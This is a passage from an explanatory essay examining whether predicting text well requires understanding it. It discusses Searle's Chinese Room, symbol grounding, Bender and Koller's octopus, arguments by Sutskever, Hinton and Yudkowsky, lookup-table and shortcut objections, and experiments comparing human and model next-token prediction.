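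Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that style is evidence about which critic is writing. The predictor has made no mistake about the text. Its probabilities are estimates of what people will write about Ben, and it would be a mistake to treat them as opinions about him. A predictor that represented both critics accurately might understand their dispute better than either of them does. The theorem therefore counts less against the predictor than against using these probabilities to judge what it understands. Consistency alone is also too easy to achieve, since, as Dragonevskiy notes, a model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 passes.

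### The Chinese Room

John Searle would have rejected all of these accounts. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he disputed the claim that some programs literally understood the stories they answered questions about. Roger Schank's group at Yale had given one such program general information about restaurants. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story didn't include that detail.

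Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, identifying all of them purely by shape. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he hands out are the answers. Even if the rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. But he is doing everything a computer would do if it ran those rules as a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Searle adds that the computer has no understanding at all, whereas he at least partly understands German.

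The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, with its rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks because it assumes the man can report everything that goes on in him. Someone could memorise the rules of a chess program that writes its moves as strings of digits, and beat strong players without knowing that the digits had anything to do with chess. The procedure could still keep track of the game without his knowing it. In the same way, Searle's rules might have the man keep slips of paper that record where the coin is and where Ana thinks it is. He couldn't read the slips, but his answers would depend on them. The room would then contain a situation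 model that he didn't know about.

Searle could grant all this and still deny that it amounts to understanding. He argues that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target was functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, whatever material plays those roles. A functionalist can say that understanding the story consists only in having slips that play the right role. Searle holds that a machine would also need causal powers equal to the brain's. The thought experiment makes this disagreement clear but cannot settle it.

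### The dictionary and the octopus

Searle's complaint mixes two objections, that a computer has no conscious understanding and that nothing links its words to things. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) separates them, arguing that meanings need some kind of grounding but that understanding language does not require consciousness.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad had treated the link between words and things as a problem in its own right. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries. The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is how symbols can mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. He proposed tying a basic set of words to the ability to recognise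 things through the senses, and building the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a description.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system can be connected to the world without having senses of its own. They argue that its internal states need the right causal history, and that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Their favoured examples are models trained further on people's judgements of their answers, so the argument helps less with base models. They also don't claim that such models understand anything. Another reply is that people rely on others for much of their own connection to the world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. A text-only system's word "coin"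 might refer to coins in the same way, although Putnam had seen trees and such a system has no experience of objects outside text.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply the problem to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. Intents are about something outside language, even if it is only a bank account or an imaginary world. They argue that a system trained only on the form of text is never exposed to these intents.

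"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies well, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say similar things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help, and A would notice the deception if A survived.

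Searle's thought experiment and the octopus have opposite implications for the necessity claim. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect and denies that there is any understanding behind them. Bender and Koller are sceptical about language models but accept something like the necessity claim, because they expect a system without understanding to give wrong answers sooner or later. If they are right, predicting well enough for long enough does require understanding, and a system that learns from text alone will never predict that well for that long.

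Their forecast has held up poorly. Bender and Koller tried the plea about the bear on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it continued "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice on such questions. They don't cleanly refute the forecast, because post-training, and often training on images, has given them more than bare text. But their success does suggest that the octopus would fail partly because of which text it learned from. Two people's small talk over a cable contains little about fighting off bears, whereas the web contains a great deal. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference to their argument. They also concede that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate accurately, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success is interpreted this way, none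 can count as evidence against the theory.

Another of their examples is more convincing. A system is trained on English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. It has no way to tell which shapes are dogs. Being able to pick out a dog, or a coconut, is part of what people know about these words. Predicting the next word never tests this ability, because both the questions and the answers are text.

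Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that this missing part, reference, is the core of meaning. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the paper rectangles. A stamp could be made of glass, or be a code bought online, as long as people pay for it to get a letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in how its concept connects to others, as the concept of a stamp connects to payment, letters and delivery. Reference is one optional part of that role. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it knows something about what "coconut" means, just as people knew something about what "water" means before they learned that water is H₂O.

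Researchers disagree about whether a system could pick up these connections from text. Bender and Koller call text a projection of people's intents and think it hopeless to recover the intents from it. Piantadosi and Hill also call text a projection, but point to mathematical results showing that a single series of measurements is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a whole system that changes over time. The analogy shows that intuition is a poor guide to what text can reveal, but not that text reveals enough, which Piantadosi and Hill treat as a question for experiments. They add that settling what a model means requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, and that looking at its training data or objective isn't enough.

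### Where the necessity claim can be tested

Whether "good prediction requires understanding" is a hypothesis, a truism or a mistake depends on which of these accounts the speaker has in mind.

| What "understanding" means | Status of the necessity claim |
|---|---|
| Keeping a situation model and using it | Testable, by looking inside predictors |
| Dependable answers (Leyton-Brown and Shoham) | Nearly true by definition for an ideal predictor, testable for a merely good one |
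| Mechanisms that connect things, facts and rules (Beckmann and Queloz), or conceptual roles (Piantadosi and Hill) | Testable, by looking inside predictors |
| Consistent probabilities across contexts (Dragonevskiy) | Provably false for an ideal predictor of some sources |
| Recovering intents about the world (Bender and Koller) | Testable if failures must show up in the text, false by definition if learning from text can never count |
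| Conscious grasp, or the causal powers of a brain (Searle) | False as soon as any program predicts well |

The second row is nearly a truism. On this account, understanding is just giving good answers, and by Mahoney's reduction an ideal predictor gives good answers in suitable contexts. We learn nothing from this about what happens inside the predictor. Evidence can't change the last row either, because Searle's premises imply that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program.

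Imagining oneself in the situation can likewise mean two things. It can mean representing the room from Ana's position, including what she could and couldn't see, and researchers can look for such a representation in a network. It can also mean having an experience of being there. A predictor's score in the guessing game is not evidence for or against such an experience, even if it always predicts "left" correctly.

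## The argument that good prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example of the claim that predicting text well requires understanding it. He presented it on 15 March 2023 in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Alan Thompson published the transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and puzzling clues. On the last page the detective promises to name the criminal, and the text breaks off at "that person's name is". Sutskever argued that as a network gets better at predicting words like the missing one, its understanding of the text keeps increasing. Later that month he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the "underlying reality" that led to it.

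Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn about the dangers of advanced AI, give the example of a physics professor in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a transcript on the internet, a student asks the professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that to predict the answer, a system has to predict the silent thoughts, which depend on how the professor understands the question and what the professor knows. They conclude that a system that predicts a new answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

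The missing point in Williamson's geometry proof is a mathematical example of the same kind. An informed reader has almost no doubt about the next token. He contrasts the proof with the opening of a 1909 book on algebra, which introduces a monkey called Genius. There, a reader can make reasonable guesses about what comes next but can't be sure of any of them. Williamson thinks most people have examples like the monkey in mind when they picture next-token prediction as a statistical game, but completing the proof is also next-token prediction.

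Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (8 October 2023) that "you have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately". He gives a fuller version of the argument in Rothman's *New Yorker* profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (13 November 2023). To be really good at predicting the next word, he says, you have to understand what people are saying, and "that's the only way". He concludes that anyone who trains a network to be really good at it is "actually forcing it to understand".

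### Three premises

These examples all rest on the same argument:

1. The situation that a text describes fixes some of its next tokens.
2. No other feasible route leads to those tokens, so a predictor that gets them right must have worked out the situation.
3. Working out the situation amounts to understanding the text.

If all three are true, a predictor that gets these tokens right understands the text, at least at those points.

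The first premise is plainly true. In the story about Ana's coin, the next word is "left" because Ana was in the garden when Ben moved the coin. If we add that she watched him through the window, the next word becomes "right", even if the rest of the wording stays the same. The premise doesn't cover how common such tokens are, and many tokens depend on little more than grammar or habit.

The third premise depends on what "understanding" means. Someone who counts a working situation model as understanding will accept it, and Searle would not.

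The argument depends mainly on its second premise, that understanding is the only way to be good at autocomplete, which Hinton asserts without support. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) asked how Hinton knows this, then reversed the argument. If we start from the premise that ChatGPT doesn't understand, then understanding can't be the only way to be good at autocomplete, because ChatGPT is very good at it. The commenter considered this premise about as strong, or as weak, as Hinton's.

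As a test, Hinton told GPT-4 that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years. CBS News reports that GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, because painting those would waste resources and might leave the colours mismatched. This is a good answer, and it is hard to see how it could come from word frequencies alone. But GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so the answer doesn't come purely from learning to predict text, and a right answer doesn't reveal how the system got it. The second premise is a claim about every possible way to predict well. A single feasible way to do so without understanding would refute it, so one success can't establish it.

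### Why the predictor can't be a table

If feasibility doesn't matter, there is certainly an alternative to understanding. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies. It stores every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. After each remark by the judge, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block argued that this machine has no intelligence, even though it answers as an intelligent person would.

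A table that listed every possible text, with the true probabilities of its next token, would be an ideal predictor. It would have separate, unconnected rows for the story in which Ana is in the garden and the story in which she watches through the window.

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Joar Skalse describes a version that learns. The program saves all its training text in a table. If the text so far is in the table, the program predicts from what followed it in training, and otherwise it gives every token the same probability. With enough training text, its log loss falls to the entropy. Skalse uses this program against an argument that larger language models will eventually become generally intelligent. It also matters for the second premise, because it shows that a program with unlimited text and memory can learn to predict as well as possible without any understanding. The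 argument that good prediction requires understanding therefore has to be about predictors of a realistic size.

Even a table limited to realistic text would be too large to build. Most of the 10¹⁴³ possible texts of up to a hundred letters are gibberish and could be left out, and Shannon's measurements allow a rough count of the rest. If English has an entropy of one bit per letter, guessing a whole text of *n* letters is like guessing *n* coin tosses, so there are about 2ⁿ likely texts of that length.

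| Text before the missing token | Length | Rows needed at one bit per letter |
|---|---|---|
| The story about Ana's coin | 180 letters | 10⁵⁴ |
| A paragraph of about fifty words | 266 letters | 10⁸⁰ |
| A detective novel | 450,000 letters | a 1 followed by about 135,000 zeros |

The coin story alone would need more rows than the Earth has atoms, and the fifty-word paragraph would need about as many as the observable universe has. The exact entropy of English makes little difference. The table would have as many rows as the observable universe has atoms once the text reached 204 letters at Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter, or 443 letters at his lower bound of 0.6 bits.

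This count is generous because it assumes that each row fits into a single atom and that the machine can find it instantly. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used more realistic physics in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He first derived a limit from the age of the universe, then tightened it by accounting for communication time. A bigger table has to store some of its rows further away, and no signal can retrieve them faster than light. In a summary on his blog, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber concludes that such a machine could pass a test of at most a few seconds, which he considers too short to count as a Turing test.

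Even if the table could be stored, someone would have to fill it in. Counting which words follow each text on the web would leave almost every row empty. People could read each text and write down what they expect to come next, but then they would be doing the understanding, and the table would only record it.

Actual models are very small by comparison. Llama 2 7B takes up about 14 gigabytes. At 20 bytes per row, a table of that size would have 700 million rows, enough to cover the likely texts about thirty letters long. People have built tables this large. Williamson mentions one from 2006 that gives the frequencies of more than a billion five-word sequences, and older translation programs relied on such tables. He also reprints a text that Shannon produced in 1948 by choosing each word according to how often it follows the one before. The text, which begins "The head and in frontal attack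 on an English writer", isn't about anything, although each word fits the one before it.

Neural language models have worked without stored sentences from the start. The abstract of Hinton's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol describes a tiny one he built in the 1980s, which could correctly complete sentences it had never seen. It had learned a set of features for each word, and how the features of the words so far predict those of the next word.

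### Shortcuts

Since a good predictor can't be a lookup table, it has to use patterns that hold across many texts, but those patterns might not concern the situation a text describes. The predictor could instead use an enormous collection of rules of thumb that each help in some contexts and fail in others.

Skalse gives the example of a child who gets a decent score in an arithmetic test by memorising special cases, such as that anything times 0 is 0 and anything times 1 stays the same. There are 100 ways to multiply two digits from 0 to 9. A child with separate tricks for 0, 1, 2, 5 and 9 gets 75 of them right and may have no idea what multiplication is. A tester who saw only those 75 answers would have no reason to suspect this lack of understanding.

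The detective novel also has shortcuts. If all 50,000 tokens were equally likely, the missing name would have a loss of 15.6 bits. Grammar shows that the next word is a name, so if the novel has ten equally likely characters, the loss falls to 3.3 bits. Anyone who has read a few detective novels will also rule out the victim, the detective and whoever the police arrested early on, and will suspect the helpful friend whose alibi nobody checked. If this leaves three equally likely suspects, the loss falls to 1.6 bits before the reader has used any clues. Removing those last 1.6 bits requires solving the case, unless the novel is famous enough that reviews and study guides on the web give the murderer's name.

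Yudkowsky and Soares's professor is a better example in this respect because they specify that the answer is new, so a system can't get it by remembering earlier transcripts or knowing how professors tend to talk. The system could still use a different method from the professor's, such as solving an equation where the professor pictured an experiment. That would also be physics, so the example supports the conclusion that the system can reason about physics, but not that it has to go through the professor's thoughts. The argument's weakness is that it only describes what would be true of a system that predicted such answers, and a system can predict most of the internet well without getting them right.

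Gelman bases his objection to Hinton on his own work. In research meetings, when a colleague's problem reminds him of something, he suggests a statistical method or a kind of graph. He calls this a shallow sort of autocomplete, and it often helps. At other times he has to stop and reason carefully, which feels as different to him as running does from jogging. He thinks Hinton overlooks this difference, perhaps because Hinton is always focused.

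This shows that a person can produce useful continuations without thinking a problem through. It is weaker evidence that understanding plays no part in them. In the comments, Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter cited the psychologist Herbert Simon's theory that people learn by packing chains of reasoning into quick associations, which they can then use without repeating the steps. Gelman's associations may draw on decades of careful statistics in this way. He also says that he sometimes reaches a sticking point where association isn't enough. Hinton's claim is about someone who is "really good" at prediction, who would have to predict well at those points too.

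Longer versions of the coin story give another reason to doubt that shortcuts are always enough. Suppose each event is one of four: Ana leaves, Ana returns, Ben moves the coin to the left drawer, or Ben moves it to the right drawer. Ten events can then form about a million sequences, although some make no sense. A predictor that needed a separate rule for each sequence would soon run out of room to store them. A predictor that keeps a record of where the coin is, whether Ana is in the room and where she thinks the coin is needs only four rules, one for each kind of event, however long the story gets. A single shortcut, such as "choose the drawer where Ana last saw the coin go", could also cover every sequence, but to apply it the predictor has to keep the same record to work out which moves Ana saw.

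A situation model is more useful for predicting long and unusual texts than short and typical ones, where shortcuts work well. The rule "choose the first drawer mentioned" gets the original story right. A predictor given mostly short stories could have a low average loss without keeping any record of Ana's beliefs. The second premise is therefore more plausible for a predictor that succeeds on every variation of a story than for one that only does well on ordinary text.

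### The chess precedent

People have been wrong before about which abilities a task requires. According to Skalse, many used to think that a program could not beat every human at chess without planning in terms of abstract concepts such as "controlling the centre". Searching through possible moves turned out to be enough. Such a program tries each legal move, each possible reply, and so on for several moves, then scores the resulting positions with a formula that weighs the pieces and where they stand. It plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second.

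Human readers find the murderer by following the clues, but that doesn't show that every predictor has to. Before 1997, an argument much like Hinton's could have been made that playing chess well requires thinking about plans, since some moves are good only because of a long-term plan, a table of all positions is impossible, and human masters find these moves by thinking about plans. But that was only the way people knew about, and there could be others.

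However, Skalse points out that the same kind of search, even with clever scoring rules, could not beat the best humans at Go, where programs succeeded only with the help of neural networks. Deep Blue lacked a human player's concepts, but it did have a model of the game, because its search required an exact record of where every piece stood. Chess is therefore evidence against the idea that a strong predictor must think as a human reader does, but not much evidence against the weaker claim that it must keep track of the situation.

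### What the loss rewards and what a network learns

Hinton also goes further than the three premises allow when he says that training *forces* a network to understand. The premises concern a predictor that gets certain tokens right, so his claim follows only if training produces such a predictor.

In his April 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky collected some of the hardest tokens to predict. He was arguing against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply the primes 89 and 97 and write "8,633, 89, 97" in a minute, but a predictor that has seen only "8,633" has to find the factors.

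Yudkowsky's next example is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. Computing the code is easy, but recovering the text from the code is practically impossible. If a web page gives the code first and the text second, a predictor has to recover the text from the code. Predicting a human error is also harder than making it. A person who works out 17 × 24 as 398 has just slipped, but a predictor has to know the person well enough to expect 398 rather than the correct 408. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who makes all the mistakes of the person she plays without being prone to them herself.

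Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, because the writer may only be recording what happened. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, illustrates this with an example from Yudkowsky and Soares in which doctors write case histories of patients with a disease they don't understand. The doctors can simply note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever, while a model has to predict the fever before reading about it. According to the newsletter, a weak model guesses "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but a network that keeps getting more accurate eventually has to form a theory of the disease.

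Yudkowsky concludes that the task of GPT models is harder than being a human. A commenter agreed that the task has no ceiling at the human level, but objected that one can infer very little from its difficulty about what a model will learn. People who try to predict winning lottery numbers would gain a great deal if they succeeded, but this reveals almost nothing about how their minds work. Brains and networks both have limited resources and use them where they reduce errors most efficiently. Learning to predict someone's systematic mistakes may be worth the effort, and the easiest way may be to go through the same faulty steps, but predicting random slips would take far too many resources. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only to refute the idea of a human ceiling. The commenter accepted that conclusion but still thought parts of the essay argued for it poorly.

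The commenter's objection is right, and the hash shows why it matters for Hinton's claim. The text determines the hash, and there is no shortcut for recovering the text from the hash, so the first two premises hold. But as another commenter explained, a model trained on such pages would print a meaningless code followed by unrelated text. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each of which must reduce the loss slightly. A network halfway to cracking a hash predicts no better than one that hasn't begun, so the network never learns to crack it, even though doing so would reduce the loss.

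The detective novel is different because a network can improve its prediction by following only some of the clues. If a clue rules out one of three suspects, the loss on the name falls from 1.6 bits to 1 bit, so training can reward partial progress. The same is true of the coin story and probably of many proofs. For texts like these, we can reasonably expect training to push a network towards working out the situation. How far it gets depends on the network, the training text and the shortcuts available.

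### "It only predicts the next token"

People who dismiss language models often argue that because a model is trained to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and can't understand anything. They reach the opposite conclusion from Hinton but make the same mistake of inferring what happens inside a network from the score it was trained to improve. Beckmann and Queloz note that we can learn little about how a model achieves its training objective from the objective itself. A collection of shortcuts and a detailed situation model can both reduce the loss.

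Scott Alexander compares training with evolution in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can use his brain to choose celibacy. Hinton made a similar comparison in the CBS News interview, saying that researchers designed only the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution", and don't really understand how the resulting networks work. Alexander adds that, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, brains learn largely by predicting what the senses will report next. If that theory is right, learning by prediction doesn't rule out understanding, because people learn largely that way and still understand things.

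These comparisons remove an objection, but they are not evidence that language models understand. Evolution produced oysters as well as mathematicians, so a process that can produce understanding doesn't always do so. To find out what training has produced, researchers have to look inside the network.

Alexander describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude predicts line breaks, which are tokens like any other, in text with lines of limited length. They found that the network represents quantities such as the number of characters in the current line as positions along a curve that twists through six dimensions. By rotating such curves, it can compare the length of the line so far with the length at which it should end, rather than just learning which words tend to come before a line break. This is far from understanding a story, but the network is keeping track of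 how full the line is, which is not written anywhere in the text.

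## What counts as playing the game well

Hinton says that predicting the next word "really accurately" takes intelligence, and Sutskever says that understanding grows as prediction improves. Neither gives a score that a predictor could reach only by understanding the text. The obvious candidates are the score a person would get and the best score any predictor could get.

The human score used to look hard to match. In a research note from the 1990s, Kontoyiannis, an information theorist at Stanford, asked why people were so much more efficient than machines at estimating the entropy of text. As late as 2020, a much-cited presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed a perplexity of about 12 per word for people, against 20.5 for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. But the 12 came from a 2017 paper in which people rated sentences on a scale from clearly inhuman to clearly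 human, and didn't predict any words. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some weak language models, then extended it far beyond those models to the ratings of human sentences.

### People against small models

In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research and three colleagues directly compare humans with language models. They posted the paper in 2022 and published a journal version in 2024. Its two experiments both use OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

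In the first, 60 people played a guessing game on a website for $30 an hour. They were staff and advisers of the laboratory or members of a Facebook group. Each player saw the beginning of a page, guessed the most likely next token, saw the true one and then guessed the next. The players made 18,530 guesses. The team left out the 6.3% of tokens that players could not enter, such as line breaks.

Players got 29% of the tokens right on average. GPT-3 got 56% on the same text, although the team's original post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, had put it at 49%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. (People do much better with letters, because most letters in the middle of a word are nearly certain.)

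The comparison may be unfair, because the models had trained on this task with billions of examples and the players had hardly trained at all. When we say that a program is better than people at Go, we are comparing it with professionals who have spent years on the game. But Shlegeris and colleagues found that practice didn't seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. The researchers accept that some people might beat a medium-sized model with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones.

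Five hours is far less than years, so this answers only part of the objection. Players were also unfamiliar with how the models split text into tokens. When the team kept only tokens that are whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. This may be because the players had struggled with word fragments, or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. A reader's brain may also make finer predictions than the reader can report in a game. If so, the true human score is better than these experiments show, but nobody has measured it.

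### Estimating the probabilities in people's heads

The second experiment tried to measure people's log loss, which is harder because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the team asked for comparisons instead. Each player saw up to 120 tokens of a web page and two candidates for the next token, then rated how likely the first candidate was to be correct, using one of eleven levels from 1% to 99%. There were 54 participants, and the analysis used 1,640 comparisons.

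Comparisons are enough in principle. Suppose a player thinks that after "Roses are", "white" is a quarter as likely as "red" and nothing else is possible. The player must then give "red" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. In general, if *r*(*x*) is how many times as likely the player finds token *x* as the right token, then

probability of the right token = 1 / Σ *r*(*x*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the right token itself counts as 1. To avoid asking 50,000 questions, the team let GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters, propose the wrong candidates. They then corrected for how often it proposes each token, by dividing each ratio by the probability GPT-2-small gives that token and averaging the results.

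Players who knew that a machine had written one of the candidates could try to spot the machine instead of judging the text. If they thought its guesses were indistinguishable from real text, they would answer 50% every time. The team therefore multiplied the points for each question by the probability GPT-2-small gave the correct token. With this weighting, players do best by reporting how likely they find each token in the context, whatever they believe about the machine.

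People did worse than the GPT-2 models by much more than half a bit per token, but the method probably caused some of that gap. The most confident answer players could give was 99%, and someone who judged the right token 99 times as likely as each of the other 50,000 would in effect be giving it a probability of only about 1 in 500. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally poor at expressing confidence in numbers. When the team rounded everyone's answers more coarsely, the models' scores got much worse while people's barely changed, which suggests that the fine differences in people's answers carried little information. The first experiment is better evidence because it asked only for a best guess.

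A model did not have to be large to beat people in either experiment. According to the paper's summary, people consistently do worse than GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. Yet OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 says that a version twice as large answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. On questions about a passage it had just been given, that version scored 55 out of 100, compared with about 89 for people, and it often answered a "who" question with some name from the passage. A base model may do badly on questions partly because it continues text rather than answering. Even so, it is implausible that GPT-2 understood web pages better than the people it beat at predicting them.

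### Betting on letters

Thomas Cover and Roger King estimated human log loss in 1978, before the paper did. They changed Shannon's game to measure how sure people were of their guesses by having them bet on the next letter. According to Debowski (2018), a player divides all their capital among the 27 symbols, loses whatever they bet on the wrong ones, and gets back 27 times what they bet on the right one.

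A player with £1 who puts 80p on the right letter then has £21.60. Doing this on every letter multiplies the capital by 21.6 each time, a growth rate of 4.43 bits per letter. Cover and King proved that subtracting this rate from log₂ 27 (4.75 bits) gives an upper limit on the entropy in the long run. Here the limit is 0.32 bits, which equals the log loss of a predictor that gives every right letter a probability of 0.8. The winnings therefore measure log loss, and players have a financial reason to bet according to their beliefs.

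Ren and colleagues report that twelve people bet on 75 letters from the Jefferson biography that Shannon had used, and their estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter. Two people bet on 220 letters from a popular psychology book and got 1.26 and 1.30. Combining the bets on the Jefferson passage gave 1.25. Later work, such as Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996), quotes this last figure.

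These samples are tiny. *Evaluating the Human Language Model* adds that people bet irrationally, overrating unlikely events, so their estimates come out too high. Betting is also exhausting. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants gave up, and the researchers went back to Shannon's version. Their estimate of 1.22 bits comes from the thousand best sessions. Using all the sessions gave about 1.4.

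By then, machines had caught up on letters too. Ren and colleagues cite a neural network from 2019 that reached 1.08 bits per letter on Wikipedia text reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols. The people were tested on different texts and had at most about a hundred letters of context, while the network could use several hundred. Ren and colleagues still suggest, based on this comparison, that people may be unable to beat machines at guessing letters. The gap has since widened, and Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models predict upcoming words so much better than readers do that they have become worse models of human reading.

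### Shannon's game with 10,000 letters of context

In December 2025, Scheibner and colleagues had four language models, with between one and eight billion parameters each, play Shannon's game on tens of thousands of web pages. With 100 characters of context, the models' log loss fell within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Shannon had taken his results to suggest that the entropy levels off at about 100 characters, but the models' log loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, or around 2,000 words, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly.

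Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and their curve did seem to flatten out. On the web pages, about half of the improvement with longer context came from a growing share of tokens that the model could predict with near certainty, and the other half came from slightly better predictions of the remaining tokens. Scheibner and colleagues also followed one model through training. It soon reached nearly its final score with short contexts, but it learned to use distant text much more slowly.

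One explanation for the slow decline is that a longer text gives a better idea of its topic and style. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that if this were the whole explanation, less than half a bit of uncertainty per character would remain once the topic and style were known. They think it more likely that words depend directly on other words thousands of characters away.

Such dependence could come from following a plot, or more simply from recalling names, phrases and menu items that recur on a web page. A model that can look back over the whole page will predict these well. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) tested this kind of memory by having people and GPT-2 predict words in texts with repeated passages. The model's predictions were very similar to people's the first time a passage appeared, but the two soon diverged when it was repeated. The researchers traced the difference to a few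 components in a middle layer of the network that look back at earlier text. When they made these components favour recent words, the model's predictions became much more like people's. Some of the advantage that models have over people is therefore just better recall of the page.

### How an average hides a failure

People understand web pages but still predict the next token worse than small models do, because predicting most tokens tests something other than understanding. According to the team's original post, next-token prediction is substantially about guessing sentence structure and word choice. A reader who knows what an author is about to say may have no idea whether the author will write "big" or "large", "that's" or "that is". A model trained on millions of pages has learned how common each choice is, which gains it a fraction of a bit each time.

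Suppose that one token in 200 depends on the situation the text describes, as "left" does in the story about Ana's coin. A predictor that ignores the situation gives each of these tokens a sixteenth of the probability that an ideal predictor would, say 0.05 instead of 0.8. Its loss on each one is therefore 4 bits higher, which averages out to 4/200, or 0.02 bits per token, over the whole text.

Compare this predictor with a reader who gets every situational token exactly right but is slightly worse at everything else.

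| | Extra loss on the 1 token in 200 that needs the situation | Extra loss on each other token | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that ignores the situation | 4 bits | 0 | 0.02 bits |
| Reader who follows the situation | 0 | 0.1 bits | 0.10 bits |

The reader ends up five times further from the ideal than the predictor, so a tester who saw only the averages would conclude that the predictor understood the text better.

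The gaps between real models are far larger than 0.02 bits. Shlegeris and colleagues measured two open models on the same large body of text and found a perplexity of 12.9 for GPT-Neo-1.3B and 9.6 for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. The difference is 0.43 bits per token, and it was 0.51 on text held back from training. An extra loss of 0.02 bits would raise GPT-J's perplexity only from 9.57 to 9.70, which is well within the measurement's margin of error of 0.64. One model could therefore beat another by a wide margin without improving on situational tokens, and a model could lose its whole ability to follow situations without a noticeable change in its average loss.

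The figure of one in 200 is an assumption, and it would be much too low for a detective novel and too high for a price list. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because about one token in nine would have to depend on the situation, at 4 bits each, for the loss from ignoring it to match the gap between those two models.

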